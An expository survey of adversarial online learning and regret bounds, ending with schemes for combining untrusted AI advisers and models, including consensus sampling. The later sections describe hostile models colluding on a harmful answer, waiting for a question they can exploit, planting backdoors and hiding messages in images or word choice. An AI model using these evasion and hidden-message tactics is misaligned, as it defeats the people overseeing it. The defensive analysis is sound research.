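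Low regret does secure the guarantee v of the single decision. Over T rounds, the adversary's choices form a distribution over states, and by the minimax theorem some action has an average payoff of at least v against that distribution. An agent with regret R therefore averages at least v − R/T per round. It doesn't need to know v or the list of states, and it earns more if the adversary's choices favour one action.

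### When the agent sees every payoff

An agent that does not randomise can have a regret close to T. The adversary predicts which supplier the buyer will order from each day, makes that supplier bad and makes all the others good. The buyer then gets nothing, while the best fixed supplier is good on at least a fraction 1 − 1/n of the days, which means at least half the days with two suppliers and nearly all of them with a million.

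Randomising helps, and how much it helps depends on what the agent sees afterwards. Resler and Mansour (2018), in *Adversarial Online Learning with noise*, give the example of an investor who puts all their money into one stock each day. In the evening the investor can look up how every stock did. With this full feedback, the standard method is exponential weights, or Hedge:

1. Give each of the n actions a weight of 1.
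2. In each round, draw an action with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. When the payoffs appear, multiply the weight of each action a by e^(η·uₜ(a)), where η is a small positive number.

To bound the regret, follow the total weight. It starts at n. After T rounds it is at least e^(ηG), the weight of the best action, where G is that action's total payoff. In a round where the agent's expected payoff is g, the total weight grows by a factor of at most e^(ηg + η²/8), by Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities. Multiplying these factors over all rounds and comparing the result with e^(ηG) gives

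R ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8

A large η makes the agent jump after short runs of luck, and a small one makes it slow to follow a good action. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln n / T), and the bound is then

R ≤ √(T ln n / 2)

For 10,000 rounds, this is about 59 with two actions and 263 with a million. Only the logarithm of the number of actions matters, because an action's weight grows exponentially with its payoff. The best action starts with 1/n of the total weight, and a lead of (ln n)/η in payoff makes up for that.

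Little improvement on the bound is possible when n is large. If the adversary sets every payoff by a fair coin toss, every method has an expected total of T/2, but the action that turns out best will have earned more by luck. With a million actions and 10,000 rounds, the best action ends up about 240 above T/2, close to the bound of 263. With two actions, it ends up only about 28 above.

Some problems are easier than their number of actions suggests. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) cites a regret bound of order √(LT) for right-or-wrong payoffs, where L is the Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of errors an adversary can force on someone who must predict, for one state after another, whether a hidden action is right. If only one label is right in each state, L is 1, because the first "yes" identifies the hidden action. Regret in the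 labelling problem is then of order √T even with infinitely many labels, although the guaranteed accuracy is zero.

Hedge also gives a second proof of the minimax theorem for an agent with finitely many actions. If the adversary answers each pₜ with the state that minimizes the agent's payoff, that payoff is at most maxₚ min_q U(p, q) in every round, the value when the agent commits first. But some fixed action averages at least min_q maxₚ U(p, q) against the states that occurred, and the agent's average is at most R/T lower. The two sides of the theorem therefore differ by at most R/T, which tends to zero as T grows. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) devotes a chapter to such connections between regret and games.

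### When the agent sees only its own payoff

A website that shows each visitor one of n advertisements can record whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits", where a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays.

The algorithm Exp3 runs exponential weights on estimates of the missing payoffs. It works with losses, where the loss of an action is 1 minus its payoff. After drawing action a with probability pₜ(a), it estimates that action's loss as

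(1 − uₜ(a)) / pₜ(a)

and the loss of every other action as 0. It then multiplies the weight of each action by e^(−η · estimated loss). The division corrects for actions that the agent rarely tries. If an action has a 1% chance of selection and a loss of 1, its estimate is 100 in one round out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, which is right on average.

These estimates vary much more than the payoffs. Resler and Mansour's general inequality for exponential weights bounds the regret by (ln n)/η plus η times the sum of the squared estimates, weighted by the agent's probabilities. With full feedback, this weighted sum grows by at most 1 per round. With Exp3 it can grow by as much as n per round on average, because each action contributes pₜ(a)² · (1/pₜ(a))² = 1 when its loss is 1. The bound is therefore (ln n)/η + ηnT, which is 2√(nT ln n) at the best η. Kosoy reports that the best achievable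 regret is of order √(nT), so a better method can remove the logarithm but not the factor of √n.

The lower bound comes from an adversary who makes one of the n actions slightly better than the rest. That action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ, and the others do so with probability 1/2. The agent needs to try the better action about 1/Δ² times to distinguish it from the others, but over T rounds it can try each action only about T/n times. If Δ is about √(n/T), the agent can't reliably find the better action, and its total reward is about ΔT, or √(nT), less than if it had always chosen that action.

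The table compares the two kinds of feedback, leaving out constants for the bandit case.

| | n = 2 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret over 10,000 rounds, full feedback | 59 | 263 |
| Regret over 10,000 rounds, bandit feedback | 141 | 100,000 |
| Rounds for a regret of 0.1 per round, full feedback | 35 | 691 |
| Rounds for a regret of 0.1 per round, bandit feedback | 200 | 100 million |

A regret of 100,000 is impossible in 10,000 rounds, so that bound is uninformative, but the difficulty is real. Suppose one supplier out of a million always delivers good batches and the others never do. A buyer who reads everyone's results finds the good supplier after one day. A buyer who sees only their own deliveries has a 1% chance of finding it within 10,000 days, and expects about 50 good deliveries in that time. How much the size of the action space matters therefore depends on the feedback.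 With full feedback, going from two actions to a million multiplies the regret by 4.5. With bandit feedback, it makes learning hopeless for any agent that has fewer rounds than actions and knows nothing more about the payoffs.

### When the feedback is unreliable

Seeing every payoff is less useful if the reports can be wrong. Resler and Mansour study payoffs of 0 or 1 where each report has a (1 − ε)/2 probability of being flipped. The best achievable regret is 1/ε times as large as with accurate reports, up to constant factors and, for bandit feedback, logarithmic factors. If 45% of reports are wrong, ε is 0.1, so the regret is ten times as large and the agent needs a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same regret per round.

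The effect is worse when the noise varies and the adversary can adapt to it. If ε is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 each round and the agent can see it, the agent can ignore the noisiest reports. Its regret with full feedback is then of order T^(2/3) · (ln n)^(1/3). An agent that cannot see ε may have regret proportional to T, even with two actions. For example, the adversary can make the first action right in the noisiest 71% of rounds and the second right in the clearest 29%. The few clear reports exactly offset the many unclear ones, so the record looks the same as if the two actions had swapped roles, and the agent cannot learn from any amount of data which one is right more often.

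### Nearby actions with similar payoffs

The operator from the previous section, who sets d dials between 0 and 1, has infinitely many actions. With bandit feedback and arbitrary payoffs, the operator can't learn anything useful. If the payoffs are Lipschitz, though, each result also gives information about nearby settings. Suppose the payoff in each round changes by at most the largest change on any one dial, and the operator only uses settings on a grid with spacing h.

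The grid has about h^(−d) points. Every setting is within h of one of them, so leaving out the settings in between loses at most about hT over T rounds. Learning which grid point is best adds a regret of about √(h^(−d) · T). A finer grid lowers the first term and raises the second. They are equal when h = T^(−1/(d+2)), and the regret is then of order

T^((d+1)/(d+2))

or T^(−1/(d+2)) per round. For a million rounds, again leaving out constants, the results are as follows.

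| | d = 1 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Grid points | 100 | 100,000 |
| Regret per round | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Factor by which rounds must grow to halve the regret per round | 8 | 4,096 |

With ten dials, the operator would need about 10²⁴ rounds to bring the regret down to 0.01 per round. The exponent in the regret rate is the same as in Stone's rate for estimating a Lipschitz function from samples, after taking the square root of his squared error.

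No other method achieves a better exponent. The adversary can make all settings equally good on average, except for a bump of height h in one of the h^(−d) cells. Detecting the bump takes about 1/h² tries in the right cell, and the agent doesn't know which cell that is, so it needs about h^(−(d+2)) rounds in all. With the spacing above, that equals T. The Zooming Algorithm in Slivkins's textbook places more grid points where payoffs have been high. It can save many rounds when few settings are nearly as good as the best, but not in this worst case.

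Full feedback removes most of the difficulty. With ten dials and a spacing of 0.001, the grid has 10³⁰ points, but the natural logarithm of 10³⁰ is only 69. Over a million rounds, Hedge would have a regret of about 0.006 per round, compared with 0.32 under bandit feedback. The remaining obstacle is computation, because no computer could store 10³⁰ weights.

Regret also grows with the steepness of the payoff. If the payoff can change by up to L times the distance between two actions, the same calculation gives a regret L^(d/(d+2)) times as large. For L = 100 and a million rounds, the regret per round is about 0.05 with one dial. With ten dials the formula gives about 15, which is no limit when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The agent can therefore learn little from nearby actions under a metric where small changes can do great harm, such as edit distance for the medicine label.

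### Linear payoffs

Much larger action spaces become manageable if payoffs are linear. Each action is a list of d numbers, and its payoff is a weighted sum of them. The adversary may choose new weights in every round, and the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. The total payoff of any fixed action still depends only on the sum of each weight over all rounds, so the agent in effect has to learn only d numbers, however many actions there are.

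Kosoy cites an upper bound of order d√T, up to logarithms, for this problem. For some action sets the agent can't do better than order d√T even if the weights never change and the payoffs are merely noisy. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the regret is about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 0.32 under the Lipschitz assumption alone.

An inspector who gives verdicts on twenty lots at once has about a million possible lists of verdicts. If each verdict earns separate credit, the payoff is linear in the twenty verdicts, apart from a constant, and the regret over a million rounds is on the order of 20 × 1,000, or 0.02 per round. If the list earns credit only when all twenty verdicts are right, the payoff is not linear, and the general bound √(nT) exceeds the number of rounds. The scoring rule therefore determines whether the inspector can learn, just as it determined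 the guarantee for a single decision.

### Swap regret

A fixed action can be an easy benchmark to match. Suppose a café offered soup on cold days and salad on hot days, and sold half its portions each day. Stew would have sold out on cold days and ice cream on hot days, but neither would have sold at all in the other weather. If half the days were cold and no single dish served every day would have sold more than half its portions on average, the café has no regret. Yet it would have doubled its sales by replacing every soup with stew and every salad with ice cream.

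Swap regret measures this loss. It compares the agent with the best replacement rule φ, which assigns to each action the action the agent should have taken instead:

max_φ Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a) · [uₜ(φ(a)) − uₜ(a)]

Ordinary regret, also called external regret, allows only rules that replace every action with a single fixed action. There are n such rules but n^n replacement rules in total, and ln(n^n) is n ln n. This suggests why the classical methods need about (n ln n)/ε² rounds for a swap regret of ε per round, while (ln n)/ε² rounds are enough for external regret.

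Low external regret is enough for an agent to secure v against an adversary. Swap regret matters in games where the players' interests are not directly opposed. If all players have low swap regret, their joint behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player can gain by deviating from the action recommended to them. A traffic light is an example, since a driver who sees red has no reason to go.

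Dagan and colleagues avoid the factor of n with TreeSwap, an algorithm that can use any method for minimizing external regret as a component. If that method has an external regret of at most ε per round after M rounds, TreeSwap has a swap regret of at most ε + 1/d per round after M^d rounds, for any whole number d. Neither the regret bound nor the number of rounds depends directly on the number of actions, so the result extends to infinite action spaces with a finite Littlestone dimension. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) addresses the same problem.

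TreeSwap needs far fewer rounds than the classical formula only when the regret target is loose or the action space is enormous. With a million actions, Hedge reaches a regret of 0.1 in 691 rounds, so TreeSwap with d = 2 reaches a swap regret of 0.6 in about 477,000 rounds, compared with 38 million under the classical formula. But 0.6 is a poor result when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For a swap regret of 0.2, TreeSwap needs about 6 × 10²² rounds, while the classical formula gives only 345 million. Dagan and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable, because the number of rounds must be either about n/ε², up to logarithms, or exponential in a power of 1/ε.

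The method is more useful in games such as poker, where an action is a complete plan for every situation and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. For any fixed ε, Dagan and colleagues can compute an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium of such a game in polynomial time, which solved a long-standing open problem.

The short learning times also depend on measuring swap regret by the agent's mixed strategies, as in the formula above. If swap regret is measured by the actions the agent draws, about n/ε² rounds are necessary. This stricter measure is harder to satisfy because, if the agent draws a different action in every round, a replacement rule can choose the best action for each round separately. Under this measure, full feedback loses most of its advantage over bandit feedback. For a fixed ε, Dagan and colleagues' algorithm needs only about n rounds with bandit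 feedback, up to logarithmic factors.

### When the agent knows only part of the rules

In linear and Lipschitz bandits, the adversary can change the payoffs, but each round's payoff must still vary with the action in a regular way. This assumption fails in Kosoy's example of a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights. Residents choose between the beach and the cinema according to the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A slightly longer red light may cause many drivers to suddenly switch destinations. Kosoy assumes only that the expected total number of trips to the two places stays the same.

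An imprecise bandit, which later papers call a robust bandit, uses such partial knowledge. A hypothesis assigns each action a set of possible distributions over outcomes. For the city, this set contains every division of the trips with the right total. The agent knows which hypotheses are possible but not which one is true. In each round, it chooses an action, and the adversary then picks any distribution from that action's set. Because the adversary moves second, choosing an action at random does not protect the agent unless the actions are themselves mixed strategies.

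The benchmark is also different. Let V be the best worst-case expected payoff that an agent could secure in one round if it knew the true hypothesis. Over T rounds, the regret is TV minus the agent's expected total payoff. No agent can be sure of more than V per round. This is a weaker standard than ordinary regret, because the best fixed action always averages at least V. But low regret has a more definite meaning here, since an agent whose regret per round is small is sure to average nearly V. The agent may still do badly if V itself is low.

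Kosoy's algorithm starts with all possible hypotheses and picks the one with the highest V. It repeats the best action for that hypothesis until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses, then removes those and picks again. Meanwhile, the agent either earns what it expected or gathers evidence against the hypothesis. Kosoy proves that the regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, with a factor that depends on the dimension of the set of hypotheses but not on the number of actions. The agent only needs actions that are best under some hypothesis.

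The result requires each hypothesis to fix certain linear combinations of the average outcomes exactly, as in "the expected total is 0.7". According to Kosoy, hypotheses of the form "the expected payoff is at least 0.7" often lead to poor regret bounds, though the thesis does not give the argument in detail.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) improves the regret bound's dependence on the dimension Z of the set of hypotheses from Z² to Z, which matches ordinary linear bandits. It also extends the theory to tasks with many steps. For example, a robot working among people may be able to predict how objects move, but can describe people's behaviour only as a set of possibilities. In such tasks, regret against the best fixed plan in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Regret against V avoids this exponential growth and is of order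 √T.

The agent can still benefit from a mild environment under the weaker benchmark. More than one hypothesis may be true at once, for example "the total is 0.7" and "the total is 0.7 and at most half the trips go to the beach". Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. This requires the set of hypotheses to contain the favourable one.

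Their lower bounds depend on how much an agent can lose under hypotheses its actions barely distinguish. Let ε be how far apart two hypotheses must be for the agent to tell them apart. If the possible loss shrinks in proportion to √ε, the upper bound on regret is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound of order T^(1/2), leaving aside the difficulty of estimating the outcomes. The bounds determine whether learning is possible, even though they do not match. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep the regret below T^q for any fixed q < 1.

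Neither work deals with computing time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) examine it in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. With finitely many actions, Exp3 solves the problem efficiently, because the best fixed action averages at least V. For infinitely many actions, they give a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the actions and the outcomes each form a ball and the payoffs and constraints are linear. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and they show that no algorithm can improve on √T.

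Small changes to these conditions make the problem NP-hard. For example, the outcomes could be probabilities of finitely many events, which form a simplex instead of a ball. Or the actions could form a general polytope, a region with flat faces. In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find its best action, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best action is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning remains computationally hard.

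## Combining advisers when some may be hostile

Suppose the inspector who must accept or reject a batch can ask three advisers, all of whom know whether it is good. An honest adviser gives the right verdict and a hostile one gives the wrong verdict. If each is hostile with probability ε, independently of the others, an inspector who asks only one of them errs with probability ε. An inspector who follows the majority errs only if at least two of the three are hostile, which has a probability of

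3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

For ε = 1%, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, so two extra opinions cut the inspector's risk of error by a factor of more than thirty. The vote helps only if ε is below one half. At ε = 60%, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to each kind of question separately. Advisers who err on 1% of all questions may err on 60% of questions of one kind, and a vote makes errors on those questions more likely. If all three advisers learned from the same faulty manual, they will make the same mistakes, and a vote will change nothing.

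### When many answers are right

On a yes-or-no question, honest advisers who know the facts must agree, because there is only one right answer. Suppose instead that the advisers must write the label for the medicine, and that a thousand different labels would be acceptable. Two honest advisers who each pick one at random will agree one time in a thousand, and three advisers will nearly always submit three different labels. An inspector who then picks one of the three at random still errs with probability ε, as with a single adviser.

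Adding advisers can make the vote more dangerous. Suppose nine of eleven advisers are honest and two are hostile. There is a 96% chance that the honest advisers write nine different labels. If they do, the two hostile advisers can win with two votes by agreeing beforehand to write the same harmful label. The inspector could require a majority, but then usually no label would win.

If nobody can recognise a good answer, no method of combining advisers helps. Suppose one of a hundred answers is bad, each is equally likely to be the bad one, and every adviser picks among them uniformly at random. The advisers' picks give no information about which answer is bad, so any method that always gives an answer will choose the bad one 1% of the time, even with a thousand advisers.

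### Letting advisers judge one another's answers

Honest advisers can often recognise a good answer that they would not have written themselves. One scheme for reliability amplification, which means turning an agent that usually works into one that fails much less often, relies on this. It has three steps:

1. Three agents confer, and each proposes an answer.
2. Each agent approves as many of the three proposals as it likes.
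3. The scheme draws at random from the proposals with the most approvals.

If two of the agents are honest and approve each other's proposals, both proposals get at least two approvals and the hostile agent's gets only one. The scheme then fails only if at least two agents are hostile, so the probability of failure is again at most 3ε² − 2ε³. If honest agents cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, the probability stays at ε. In an intermediate case, where a single hostile agent gets its proposal through 10% of the time, the scheme fails about 0.32% of the time for ε = 1%. Imperfect recognition reduces the risk by a constant factor instead of squaring it.

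A lone hostile agent also keeps some influence when its own proposal loses, because it can decide which of the two honest proposals wins by approving one of them. If it sees a flaw in one that the honest agents have missed, it can make that one win. When ε is 1%, almost 3% of votes include a hostile agent, so such subtle failures could become more common than with one agent. The scheme therefore needs agents of roughly equal ability, since two people who confer with one far more capable adversary will probably not notice what it has done.

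Tasks with several steps add another difficulty, because following one adviser's first step can leave you dependent on that adviser for the rest. Suppose three mountain guides have each planned a different route. If the party takes the first turn that one of them proposes, the other two may not know how to go on. To avoid this, the guides would have to agree beforehand on a plan that any of them could complete, which would leave them less time to find a better route.

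### An adviser who is honest only some of the time

A large number of possible answers makes votes less reliable, but it can make a single adviser who may not be truthful more useful. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies an agent who knows how likely each of N states is and can consult one adviser with further information. The adviser reports truthfully with a known probability α and otherwise may report anything, and the agent plans for the worst case.

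Suppose that one of ten lots is good, each is equally likely to be the good one, and the adviser knows which it is. Let α be 0.2. An inspector who always takes the lot the adviser names is right at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

With only two lots, the same adviser is worthless, because a hostile adviser can tell the truth three times out of eight. The share of true reports is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/8, or one half, the only rate at which a yes-or-no report is useless. With ten lots, a report is useless if it is true 10% of the time and points to each wrong lot equally often. A hostile adviser cannot lower the share of true reports to 10%, because 20% are true even if every hostile report is a lie. If the adviser spreads those lies evenly over the nine wrong lots, each is named about 8.9% of the time, so the lot the adviser names is still the most likely to be good.

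The same count works for any N. To make the reports uninformative, the hostile adviser has to keep the probability qⱼ that lot j is named the same whichever lot is good. When j is the good lot, truthful reports alone name it with probability α, so qⱼ is at least α. The N probabilities add up to 1, so the hostile adviser can make the reports uninformative only if α is at most 1/N.

In this example, the inspector's guarantee is the larger of α and 1/N, even if the adversary also chooses which lot is good.

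| Number of lots | α above which advice helps | Guarantee without advice | Guarantee for α = 0.2 | Guarantee for α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 20% | 60% |

Advice is therefore easier to use when there are many lots, but mainly because the inspector would almost certainly fail by guessing. With a million lots, an adviser who is honest one time in five raises the inspector's chance of finding the good one from one in a million to 20%. That is still less than the 50% an inspector with two lots gets by tossing a coin. To guarantee 50% among a million lots, the inspector needs an adviser who is honest half the time.

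Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold always lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows. If the adviser can tell only whether the good lot is among the first five or the last five, the report is a yes-or-no one and the threshold is 1/2, even though there are ten lots. More generally, if the adviser may hold any of K different beliefs and none is a linear combination of the others, the threshold is 1/K.

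The upper limit of 1/2 has a short proof. Take any two states, and let d be the list of differences between them in the probabilities of the adviser's signals. Let B be the table of probabilities with which a hostile adviser turns each signal into each report. The reports reveal nothing about which of the two states is true only if

α · d + (1 − α) · dB = 0

Each row of B adds up to 1, so multiplying d by B only redistributes the differences in d. The total size of the entries is therefore no greater in dB than in d, and the two terms can cancel only if α is at most 1 − α.

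A low threshold also requires many actions. Suppose that 80% of lots are good and the inspector only has to accept or reject one. Accepting every lot is right 80% of the time, so an adviser who knows the truth is useful only if α is above 80%. In general, let G be the average gain from choosing the second action instead of the first, counting only the cases where the second is better, and let L be the average loss, counting only the cases where it is worse. Dworczak and Smolin show that an agent with two actions and no information of its own should follow the adviser completely if α is above

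max(G, L) / (G + L)

and ignore the adviser completely if it is below. This threshold is never less than one half, even if there are a million states.

### The trust region

Many advisers report a probability instead of naming a state, as when a computer model estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule for using such reports always amounts to choosing a trust region. The agent accepts a report inside this region unchanged and replaces a report outside it with the nearest belief on the boundary.

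With two states, the trust region is an interval that contains the agent's starting belief. Suppose a doctor starts at 50%, truthful reports are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the loss is the squared error of the doctor's estimate. Solving Dworczak and Smolin's equations then gives the following intervals.

| Probability that the adviser is truthful | Reports to take at face value |
|---|---|
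| 50% or less | none: stay at 50% |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the adviser is truthful 90% of the time, the doctor should treat a report of 97% as 76%. Truthful reports are rarely so high, but a hostile adviser who thinks the tumour is harmless will want to send a high one. In equilibrium, the hostile adviser spreads these false reports over the range above 76% so that the true probability, averaged over truthful and false reports, is 76% at each value in that range. A doctor who knew this strategy would therefore still treat 97% as 76%, so the doctor does not have to commit to the rule in advance.

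"Nearest" refers to the Bregman distance, which measures how much an agent loses by acting on the wrong belief. Let V(m, μ) be the expected payoff, under belief μ, of the action that would be best under belief m. The Bregman distance from μ to m is

D(μ, m) = V(μ, μ) − V(m, μ)

For squared error, the Bregman distance equals (μ − m)², so a doctor who acts on 50% when the right belief is 90% loses 0.16. If the payoff is instead the logarithm of the probability given to the true state, the Bregman distance is the KL divergence. It is about 1.61 for a doctor who acts on 1% when the right belief is 50%, but only 0.64 for one who acts on 50% when the right belief is 1%. Because swapping the two beliefs can change the distance, it is not a metric. It still measures how close two beliefs are by their consequences, and the agent can calculate it from its own payoffs.

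When the agent receives an untrusted report, it adopts the trusted belief closest to that report in Bregman distance. A hostile adviser steers the agent to the trusted belief farthest from the truth by the same measure. With more than two states, the trust region can be taken to be connected, but it may not be convex. Dworczak and Smolin describe a symmetric case in which the adviser's possible beliefs fill a ball and only their distance from its centre affects the payoff. The threshold is then 1/2 for any number of states, because a hostile adviser can always send the agent in the opposite direction, as on a yes-or-no question.

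All of this requires the agent to know α. A doctor who believes an adviser is truthful 99% of the time, when the real figure is 60%, will trust far too wide a range.

### Acting only where advisers agree

An agent that can turn to someone else when its advisers disagree does not need to know how often each of them is honest. Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* describes a system that answers N = 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a certain person would say. The person has time to answer only one of them. If any of the system's answers is unacceptable, the whole day goes badly. The system learns from the person's answers, and its predictions of them cost it at most R = 10 bits more in total than a good predictor's would. (A prediction costs one bit more if it gives the true answer half as much probability.)

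On a bad day the system's predictions are at least one bit worse than the good predictor's, summed over all N = 100,000 questions. A question chosen at random reveals on average only 1/N of this difference, so there may be as many as N · R, or a million, bad days before the system has used up its R = 10 bits. According to a conjecture on the page, no strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. The hard case has about 1,000 equally plausible predictors, each with one odd prediction, and each question tests only one predictor. A system that keeps an explicit list of hypotheses can reach about 1,000 by asking the person the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. Nobody had found a method for a system whose hypotheses are hidden. A harder version has a question for every string of up to 100 bits, which makes N larger than 10³⁰, so only a bound that does not depend on N would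 be useful.

Searching for questions on which predictors disagree is risky, because a hostile predictor could deliberately disagree on a strange question that does harm when put to the person. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* therefore uses only questions that come up in the ordinary course of work. One of the n predictors is good, but nobody knows which. When the predictors with good records agree, the system gives their common answer. If they differ significantly, it asks the person, passes on the person's answer and scores each predictor. A hostile predictor cannot invent a question, though it can still wait for a particular one to come up.

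In the simplest case, the good predictor is never wrong, and the system drops every predictor that makes a mistake. The system asks the person only when the remaining predictors disagree, so each question removes at least one of them. With a hundred predictors, the person answers at most 99 questions. Every other answer is correct, because the good predictor agreed with it. Neither result depends on how many answers are possible. The scheme is meant for predictions that are only approximately right, and for that case its author hoped to prove that the maximum number of questions grows not much faster than the number of predictors.

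The predictors may still disagree when the system cannot stop and ask. The author suggests searching ahead for questions that are likely to come up and settling them early. The search should be weak, because a powerful one could again find the strange questions that a hostile predictor has prepared.

Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd* considers ten agents, most of them hostile and perhaps only one or two helpful. Any agent may propose an action, which goes ahead unless another agent challenges it. The user settles each dispute after hearing both sides argue, and the loser gives the winner points that can be exchanged for computing time. One honest agent is enough to stop a harmful action if it can convince the user. Hostile agents can also challenge every good proposal, but they lose points each time they fail. The author guesses that the scheme works if and only if the arguments do.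 These arguments may be frequent, complicated and beyond the user's own ability.

### Consensus sampling

Two systems that write programs or essays will almost never produce the same text, even if both are honest. But each can calculate the probability that it would have written the other's text, and these probabilities give a measure of agreement. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses them to combine k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe, though the user does not know which. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives output y.

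1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If y fails, start again. After R failures, abstain, which means giving no output.

An output that only one model is likely to write has small numbers among its s smallest, so it rarely passes. The guarantee follows from multiplying the first and third steps. In any round, the probability of drawing y is the average of all k numbers, so the probability of drawing and accepting it is the average of the s smallest. This cannot exceed the average over the s safest models, whichever those are. Adding up over all unsafe outputs and R rounds gives

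risk ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models)

Suppose two of three models would each write a certain kind of backdoor once in a billion times, and the third always writes one. With R = 50, the combination produces such a backdoor at most once in 20 million times. Nobody has to define a backdoor beforehand, because the bound holds for every set of unsafe outputs.

In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) says the bound is useful only if safe models are extremely unlikely to cause the harm. If they fail 5% of the time, as today's models might when users try to talk them into breaking their rules ("jailbreaks"), multiplying by ten leaves no guarantee. Kalai and colleagues explain that the method also works better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas some jailbreaks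 already work on many models at once.

The method achieves its safety by sometimes abstaining. Let Z be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to that output. Each round produces an output with probability Z, so the method abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. If two of three models are honest and their distributions overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, whatever the third model does. The method then abstains at most 35% of the time for R = 10 and 0.5% for R = 50, but the bound on the risk is five times as high for R = 50. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can do better on either risk or abstention without doing worse on the other. If only a minority of the models are honest, the bound on the risk still holds, but the hostile models can make the method abstain every time.

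Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images. Two sources drew ordinary pictures, and a third hid a 20-digit card number in every picture, which nobody could see but a decoder could recover every time. Choosing a source at random would give a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced no pictures with hidden numbers across 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1 and never abstained at R = 4. This evidence is limited because the two honest sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, which different models would not. Also, with only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%.

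### The same answer in different words

Honest models can fail to overlap even if they agree on everything that matters. Suppose three models write the label for the medicine, and s is 2. The first always writes "Store below 8 °C", the second always writes "Keep below 8 °C", and the third is hostile and always writes "Store below 80 °C". Each label gets probability 1 from one model and 0 from the other two. Its two smallest probabilities are both 0, so no label ever passes and the method always abstains.

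Now suppose the method treats labels with the same temperature as one answer. "8 °C" has probabilities of 1, 1 and 0. The average of the two smallest is 1/2 and the average of all three is 2/3, so this answer passes with probability (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. A round draws it with probability 2/3 and therefore produces it with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. With R = 10, the method abstains less than once in a thousand runs. "80 °C" still has probabilities of 0, 0 and 1, and never passes.

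The method's safety depends on how it groups labels. Suppose it instead treats labels as equivalent if they differ by one character. "Store below 8 °C" and "Store below 80 °C" now count as one answer, which the first and third models both give. This combined answer passes as easily as "8 °C" did before, and half of the labels the method produces are dangerous.

Even with a good grouping, a hostile model that writes the final text can hide a message in its choice among equivalent wordings. The designer can prevent this by printing a fixed text for each answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest a similar approach for longer outputs, in which a small model that is unlikely to hide anything writes the text and larger models only supply short hints or check the result.

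*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) offers some evidence that grouping answers by meaning matters in practice. Its method combines the answers of several language models, and removing the measures of similarity in meaning lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, more than removing any other group of measures.

Differences in style can quickly reduce the overlap between honest models as texts get longer. Suppose a text involves several independent choices between two wordings, and one honest model picks the first wording 90% of the time while another picks it 10% of the time. The models overlap by 20% for one choice, by 0.2% for nine, and by about three in a million for 21. Kalai and colleagues report that earlier experiments found very little overlap between language models, even with identical training methods. They also point out that a good model may follow whatever style a text has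 begun with. In that case only the first choice separates the models, and the overlap stays at 20%. The problem does not arise on yes-or-no questions, because honest models that agree on the answer also overlap.

### Doing without abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical, and that hostile models can increase its risk by giving safe outputs a low probability. Its alternative always answers, because after R failed rounds it chooses one of the rejected outputs that came closest to passing. The paper reports that this improved safety and usefulness in its experiments. It claims that, with n models, the risk is at most n times the average risk of the safe models, plus a negligible amount.

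The claim depends on what counts as negligible. The extra amount can be as large as (1 − Z)^R, the probability that all R rounds fail, and R is at most n in the paper. With three models and Z = 0.001, this probability is 99.7%. In the label example without grouping, Z is 0 and all three labels tie, so the rule can choose "Store below 80 °C". Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can avoid this problem, because for any such method there are unsafe outputs and a set of s models for which the risk is at least 1/Z times those models' average.

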